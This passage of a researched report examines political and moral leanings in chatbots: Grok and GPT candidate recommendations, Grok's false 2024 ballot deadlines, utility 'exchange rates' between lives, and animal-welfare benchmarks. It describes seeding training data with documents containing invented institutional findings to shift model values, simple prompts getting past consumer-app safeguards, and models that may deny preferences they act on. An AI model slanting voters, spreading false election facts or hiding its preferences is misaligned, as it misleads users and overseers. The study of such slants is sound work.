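The prompt gave no information about the voter, so an even-handed model had no basis for favouring either party. As in the Japanese test, requiring a single name may have exaggerated a slight preference. But party wasn't the only factor, since Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment.

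The models also searched differently. GPT looked more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT searched more often for the Democratic candidate and sometimes overlooked the Republican, while Grok was more likely to look up both. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, the last three of which have content partnerships with OpenAI. Grok used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, but it also cited X in 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

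A voter guide could affect this test especially strongly because it may already name the candidate to choose. But it can't explain the whole result. At least 30% of Grok's answers named a Republican without citing either the guide or Turning Point Action, even assuming that every answer citing one of them named a Republican and that none cited both.

There is no evidence that either organisation wrote its pages for Grok. Like the Japanese Communist Party, they may have benefited without doing anything. But conservative groups can learn from the study which kinds of pages Grok cites when it chooses a candidate, so exposing this slant could help someone exploit it.

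### With web search turned off

At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh reran 30 of the races without web search, giving the models the candidates' names. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in five races. Grok declined in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three.

GPT appears to have a strong trained slant. Without searching, it picked the Democrat 96% of the time, almost the same rate as with search. Its searches may have been slanted too, but they weren't needed to produce this result.

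Grok picked Republicans only when it searched, which suggests that the slant came from its sources. Parikh concluded that Grok's search terms and sources determined the result. The test can't show which way Grok leans without search, because Grok made only three choices that way. All three were Democrats, but a model with no preference would pick three Democrats in a row one time in eight.

However, Grok chooses its own search terms, so its source slant could begin in training. A model that has learned to treat crime and immigration as the main issues will find different pages from one that searches for healthcare. The slant could also come from hidden instructions. Every API request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (words or parts of words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*.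 Those tokens are enough to hold detailed instructions about which sources to trust, but they could equally be technical material. Grok's maker did not comment.

Researchers could separate these explanations by swapping the models' search results. If Grok named Democrats after reading the pages GPT had found, the cause would be the pages. If it still named Republicans, the cause would be how Grok weighs what it reads.

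### Whether the consumer app matters more

OpenAI objected that the study "tested a developer API with a prompt explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation" and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same question. The Princeton audit of real ChatGPT accounts found almost no outright recommendations before the election, which supports OpenAI's objection. According to CITP Blog, the Princeton researchers also criticise audits that use the API, because consumer products differ substantially from the models behind them.

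Anthropic raised a similar objection to a study of voting information by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers replied that they had found Claude's answers through the API comparable to those on its website, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The study concerned accuracy, so this doesn't settle whether recommendations are also comparable.

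OpenAI's objection is right about people who directly ask ChatGPT whom to vote for. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get past the consumer apps' safeguards and that the resulting choices largely matched his earlier results. He was also concerned about more general conversations, such as those about which issues matter most, where a chatbot can be slanted without naming a candidate. The Yale researchers found that ChatGPT usually named a candidate once users had shared their views.

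The API also matters because other companies build products on it, and those products may lack ChatGPT's safeguards. Consumers also don't always get the same model as developers. For example, xAI made Grok 4.6 available to developers before it reached the consumer apps or X.

### Whether complaints reversed Grok's slant

In November 2025 Grok was recommending Democrats, and conservatives complained to its owner, who agreed with them. Eleven months later, Grok recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers. The tests from this period don't support the simple conclusion that the complaints reversed the slant.

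*LLMs as voting advice machines* gave models descriptions of voters' views and asked for voting recommendations. Grok 4.1 Fast split its recommendations almost evenly between the parties, but this may only mean that it matched liberal voters with Democrats and conservative voters with Republicans. The table compares this result with the others.

| Test | Version of Grok | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
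| MRC Free Speech America, November 2025 | Not stated | Choose candidates from sample ballots | Democrats |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Grok 4 | Help equally with opposed requests | 96% even-handed |
| *LLMs as voting advice machines* | Grok 4.1 Fast | Advise voters who describe their views | 45% Democrats, 48% Republicans, 7% refusals |
| Convovo, October 2026 | Grok 4.7 with search | Name one candidate | 92% Republicans |
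| Convovo, October 2026 | Grok 4.7 without search | Name one candidate | 27 refusals, 3 Democrats |

Only the last two rows use the same version and task, and they show the effect of searching, not of complaints. The ballot screenshots can't serve as a baseline for the Convovo study because they covered only a few places, people shared them for their striking answers, and PJ Media's writer couldn't reproduce the candidate recommendations. A fair baseline would have needed hundreds of races across the country, with every answer recorded.

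Almost everything else changed as well. xAI released several new models. The MRC uploaded pictures of whole ballots, while Convovo typed the name of one race and forbade hedging. Grok could also find different pages, because the candidates had changed and groups had published new guides for the midterms. Grok might have given different answers even if xAI had changed nothing.

The complaints could still have had an effect. Musk had changed Grok's answers before and had a large stake in the midterms, and xAI was advertising Grok as the alternative to "woke" models. But motive alone doesn't establish what xAI did. The only evidence in the ballot case is the complaint, whereas the July 2025 case has dated complaints, public promises, new instructions and a test that varied only those instructions.

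To test the conclusion properly, xAI could run the November 2025 version and Grok 4.7 on the same races, with the same instructions and a saved copy of the same web pages. It could then add the newer instructions and search tool one at a time. Musk's sympathy with the complainants made changes easier to obtain, but outsiders probably can't run this test to verify them, because they need the old model and the hidden text.

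### The wrong ballot deadlines of 2024

A factual complaint about Grok had a clearer outcome. On 21 July 2024, hours after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, Grok began stating that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, which implied that the Democrats couldn't replace him there. Grok cited a conservative pundit's post on X, according to Engadget's *X's Grok chatbot is misleading voters about the presidential election*. Minnesota's deadline was in fact 26 August.

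Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, had his staff contact X and called the response the equivalent of a shoulder shrug. Grok repeated the claim for ten days, and people's posts spread it to millions. On 5 August, Simon and the secretaries of state of Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Musk (Fernando, 2024, *5 U.S. states push Elon Musk to fix Grok*). They asked him to have Grok direct election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the secretaries' national association. ChatGPT already did this.

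Later that month, X placed a notice above Grok's answers to election questions, directing users to Vote.gov for accurate information, Fortune (2024) reports. The officials welcomed the change, although they had requested a different site. According to their letter, Grok had stopped repeating the false deadlines before they wrote it, so the letter may have prompted the notice but not that correction.

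A wrong deadline is easier to correct than a political leaning because each state has one official deadline. Simon's office could prove Grok wrong by pointing to the official date, without asking it hundreds of paired questions, and anyone could check the new answer the same way. The error favoured Republicans, but nobody could plausibly defend the wrong date as a matter of opinion. X could also send users to a government website for the right answer, which it couldn't do for a question about whom to vote for.

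The notice didn't make Grok reliable on voting rules in general. In September 2026, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) rated 66% of Grok 4.3's answers to voters' questions as accurate and complete, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5. xAI could check the remaining third against the official rules and count how many it had fixed. It has no comparable standard for checking the 92% of Convovo's answers that named a Republican.

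## Moral leanings and the groups that take them up

Unlike a slant against a political party, many moral leanings have no organised opponent, because those they disadvantage are either animals or people who don't think of themselves as a group. Campaigners have still taken up two of these leanings, in how models weigh the lives of people in different countries and in how much weight they give to animals.

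### An exchange rate between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, inferred this from many prompts that each described two states of the world and told the model to answer only "A" or "B".

Suppose the choices are about saving 1, 5 or 25 people in Country A or Country B. The researchers ask about pairs of these outcomes several times, in both orders, and count how often the model picks each one. They then give every outcome a score, called a utility, so that the gaps between the scores match the vote shares. The probability of picking x over y is

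Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies, and Φ (the standard normal distribution) converts the gap between two outcomes' average utilities into a probability. If each outcome is picked half the time, their averages are equal. If the square root equals 1 and x is picked 84% of the time, x's average is higher by 1.

Next, they fit a curve for each country, U = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives saved. The value of a reflects how much the number matters to the model's choices, and b is the country's head start. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 0 for Country A and 1.6 for Country B, the utilities are:

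| Lives saved | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Saving five people in Country A has the same utility as saving one in Country B, so the exchange rate is five to one.

This calculation can turn a modest preference into a shocking ratio. If a were 0.5 instead of 1, one life in Country B would equal about 25 in Country A. The model would pick Country B just as often as before when one life was at stake in each country, and would only be less responsive to the number of lives.

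GPT-4o also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones, and it valued one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model might deny such preferences if asked directly.

### Whether forced choices create the preference

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale that included it.

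They conclude that the test largely created the ranking. But Mazeika and colleagues' method can detect indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, so a model indifferent between countries should have produced exchange rates near one to one. GPT-4o may also have learned that "No preference" is the expected answer to a question about whose life matters more.

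Mazeika and colleagues also repeated their questions in seven languages, with typos, with different wordings and labels, and after long passages of computer code. The utilities stayed highly correlated. However, the outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, and across such a wide range the correlation can stay high even if the utilities of similar outcomes change.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues found changes of this kind in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). They had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task. The rankings of all 50 outcomes correlated at 0.96 on average between contexts. But for outcomes involving human lives alone, the correlation for Alibaba's Qwen3 fell to 0.42 between the two contexts that differed most. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet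 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

GPT-4o wasn't among the five models, so this doesn't refute the original finding. GPT-4o probably did favour some countries consistently when it had to choose, but "ten to one" is too precise for a number that depends on a fitted curve and may change with the task.

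Such preferences also show little sign of carrying over into ordinary decisions. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had models choose between pairs of people for promotions, loans, layoffs and evictions. Ethnicity made an extremely small difference or none, while the candidates' order in the prompt often mattered a lot. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) refitted utilities with a similar method and reported a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour.

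Models don't always take a neutral option when they have one. Researchers at Penn State let chatbots flip a coin to decide which of two patients should get a kidney, and the chatbots almost never did, according to ETV Bharat's *Who Gets The Kidney?* (2026). But those patients differed in age, health and drinking habits, which gave the chatbots some reason to choose.

### Who spread the finding

In October 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, Arctotherium (2025), applied the method to newer models and to race, sex and immigration status. The online magazine Pirate Wires published the results under the headline "AI: White Lives Don't Matter". Arctotherium said he was concerned that politicians, judges and generals use these models without knowing the models' preferences. He asked whether readers wanted the US military to accidentally put Pakistani lives before American ones. In November, Pirate Wires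 published a follow-up on political affiliation.

According to the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated nationalities more equally than GPT-4o. But GPT-5 valued a white life one-twentieth as much as a nonwhite life, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life one-eighth as much as a black life. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to treating all the groups equally.

The same method found a larger gap between nationalities in the older model, so the smaller gap in GPT-5 would count as a correction. There is no evidence that publicity caused the change. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to value lives equally because of the finding, the racial gap should have shrunk too.

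The results also helped one of OpenAI's rivals. In a hostile blog post, *The Manufactured Morality of Billionaire AI*, Shene (2025) reports that Elon Musk cited a study in November 2025 as showing that Grok alone weighed all human lives equally. Shene objects that nobody can find the study, but Musk may have meant Arctotherium's. Another blogger, in *Governments must stop AI Bias*, used Mazeika and colleagues' figures to demand government intervention and blamed left-wing universities for the bias.

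Critics on the left could make the opposite complaint about the same company. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) describes an audit of more than 20 million queries in which ChatGPT tended to rate wealthy, mostly Western regions as smarter, happier and more innovative, and placed much of Africa at the bottom. When Trhlik and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test on five other models, the direction of the bias varied by model, and every model shifted in favour of richer countries when it had no writing task. A campaigner can therefore choose the test that supports the complaint and still report its result accurately.

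No organisation represents Americans as people whose lives a chatbot might undervalue, and the harm to each of them is tiny. By the exposure rule given earlier, the main reward for publicising the finding was therefore attention, which went to people who already had an audience for complaints about "woke" AI. No one is known to have exploited the leaning. A charity working in Nigeria might benefit if donors asked a chatbot where to give, but it could do so without taking any action.

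The Center for AI Safety now publishes exchange-rate data for countries, companies and individual people, covering GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok and DeepSeek. The data include the models' reasoning for each pair, so people who distrust Arctotherium's politics can check another source. But the labels on the country files suggest that those files cover trust and welcome rather than lives saved, so they may not settle the original dispute.

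### Benchmarks for the treatment of animals

Animals can't complain about a chatbot. Sentient Futures, a group that works on AI and animal welfare, argues that blind spots about animals are especially unlikely to be corrected through other kinds of feedback. This is close to the argument that people overlook biases nobody can profit from.

Some of these blind spots are measurable. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that most models expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than the average person on a standard questionnaire, but chose to save one human over many animals more consistently than people did. They also tended to go along with statements about pigs, cows and chickens but refused to continue similar statements about cats, dogs and dolphins.

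Sentient Futures helped develop AnimalHarmBench, a test of whether a model's answers risk harming animals. *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* criticises the first version for penalising answers that could help people break the law, even to rescue animals, while treating intensive farming and animal testing as neutral because they are legal. A model could score well just by deferring to the law.

The new version, now called ANIMA (Animal Norms in Moral Assessment), began with 26 questions and has grown to 115. Another AI model grades each answer pass or fail on up to 13 points, such as whether the answer avoids treating some species as less deserving and whether it mentions large-scale harm to animals that the user didn't bring up. If someone asked for a cheap menu for 200 wedding guests, an answer that suggested chicken without mentioning how the chickens lived could fail the second of these. Control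 questions check that the model doesn't extend moral concern to things that plainly can't feel.

The UK AI Security Institute includes the test in its public collection (*ANIMA*), which makes it easy to run but isn't a government view on how much animals matter. According to the developers' funding appeal on Manifund, *Open Welfare Alignment Evals for Frontier Models*, people download the benchmark more than 8,000 times a month. The download count doesn't show whether any company has changed a model because of it.

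A model can also write thoughtfully about animals and then ignore their welfare when it acts. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests this by giving models tools to make bookings. CaML reports that adding one sentence about animal welfare to the instructions raised the scores of Claude models by 47 to 49 points, but those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini by only 4 to 6.

### Training documents that favour animals

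CaML, short for Compassion in Machine Learning, is a small nonprofit that developed ANIMA with Sentient Futures. It also writes material for training models, which is a form of seeding. CaML says openly in its funding appeal that it wants to shift future AIs towards considering the welfare of animals and digital minds. It planned to generate a million documents, at an estimated cost of about $10,000 a year out of a $159,000 budget. It has published its data and trained models and named its main funders, but one adviser and several supporters who work at AI companies remain anonymous.

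*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes how CaML makes the documents. A template tells a Gemini model to write a report or policy paper in which concern for animals leads to good results. The program picks an institution at random from a list of 50, and the template has it "confirm" the benefits of considering welfare, so these findings are invented. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found such appeals to authority especially effective. The documents never directly instruct a model to care about animals. CaML is open with people about its aims, but a company that trained on the documents would be giving its model false information about what these institutions had found.

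To test the method, CaML trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents and another copy on questions and answers that favoured animals. The first scored 77% on ANIMA and the second 40%, but the comparison was uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. After further training on 2,500 unrelated examples, the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 they were almost identical, at about 52%. CaML is more optimistic in its funding appeal, which describes large improvements that persist after typical further training.

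The same version of Gemini wrote the documents and graded the answers. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh had Grok or Claude write the documents instead, the trained models scored eight or nine points lower. The researchers suggest that Gemini's documents were better, but Gemini may have given higher grades to answers that resembled its own writing. They haven't yet checked whether human experts agree with its grades.

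CaML doesn't name any AI company that has trained on its documents. In CaML's *What Others Say*, an unnamed employee of a leading AI company says CaML is helping develop a test of how compassionate Claude is towards animals. Another expects at least some companies to adopt the method if CaML can show that it works. CaML hasn't shown this, since the effect disappeared quickly in its own experiment.

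### Why an advocacy group can do both openly

CaML uses its benchmarks to expose a leaning it dislikes, and its documents to try to create one it prefers. A group that believes models undervalue animals can sincerely see both as correcting the models.

CaML's work isn't harnessing, because CaML publicizes it. CaML also has little reason to keep it secret. Clock Tower X could reach chatbots through web pages without any AI company's permission, but CaML wants companies to add its documents to their training deliberately, so they need to know about the documents. Publicity also helps CaML raise money.

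Other groups may have different incentives. Brazilek and Tidmarsh warn that the technique can also instil undesirable values. At CaML's estimated cost, a meat producers' association could easily afford a million documents linking intensive farming to cheap food and good health. It might prefer to publish them quietly and hope that AI companies' crawlers collect them.

The association would have less need to act while models treated farmed animals much as the law does. But if chatbots began adding remarks about hens to omelette recipes, farmers and food companies would have a lot to lose, and their trade associations could pay for tests. Organised, well-funded groups would therefore oppose a leaning in favour of animals, while only a few small charities would be there to expose a leaning against them.

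### Where the middle is

Most people would agree that a Nigerian life and an American life should count equally, so a developer correcting a model that values them unequally has a target of one to one. No ratio between humans and chickens has similar support. Suppose a model always chooses to save one person over any number of chickens, and its developer retrains it so that 10,000 chickens outweigh one person. CaML might call this a correction, while a farmers' union might call it a new slant. Testing the model before and after retraining would measure how much its choices had changed, but wouldn't settle which group was right.

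Treating current law and common practice as a neutral starting point favours one side, as AnimalHarmBench's developers concluded about their first version. Public opinion also favours one side, and it varies between countries. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* reports that almost all models did worse when animal welfare conflicted with cultural or religious practices. A campaigner might see that as cowardice, while someone asking how to arrange a religious slaughter might see an unrequested paragraph about suffering as prejudice.

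Mazeika and colleagues suggest training models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group chosen to represent the public. They simulated one with AI "citizens" based on American census data, divided between Democrats and Republicans. They instructed the Democrats not to assume far-left views and the Republicans not to assume moderate ones. They may have been trying to offset the left lean of the model simulating the citizens, but this also required them to decide where the political middle was before the assembly began. An American assembly also gives Japanese people no say in the value of Japanese lives, and any assembly excludes animals such as chickens.

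Treating men and women equally doesn't make a model morally neutral either. RBC-Ukraine describes a study that asked models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or sacrifice a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. DeepSeek strongly agreed in all four cases, and Llama strongly disagreed in all four. Both models treated men and women alike, so both would pass a test for sex bias despite giving opposite moral answers. Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers, suspects that such differences come from post-training, in which companies put their own view of morality into their models.

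A chatbot's description of the evidence that fish feel pain can be checked for accuracy, and paired requests can show whether it argues equally well for and against factory farming. But neither test determines whether it should mention animal suffering to someone who only wanted a recipe. The company has to decide that, and it can at least tell users what it decided. If it deliberately trained on documents like CaML's, the FTC's proposal might require that disclosure.
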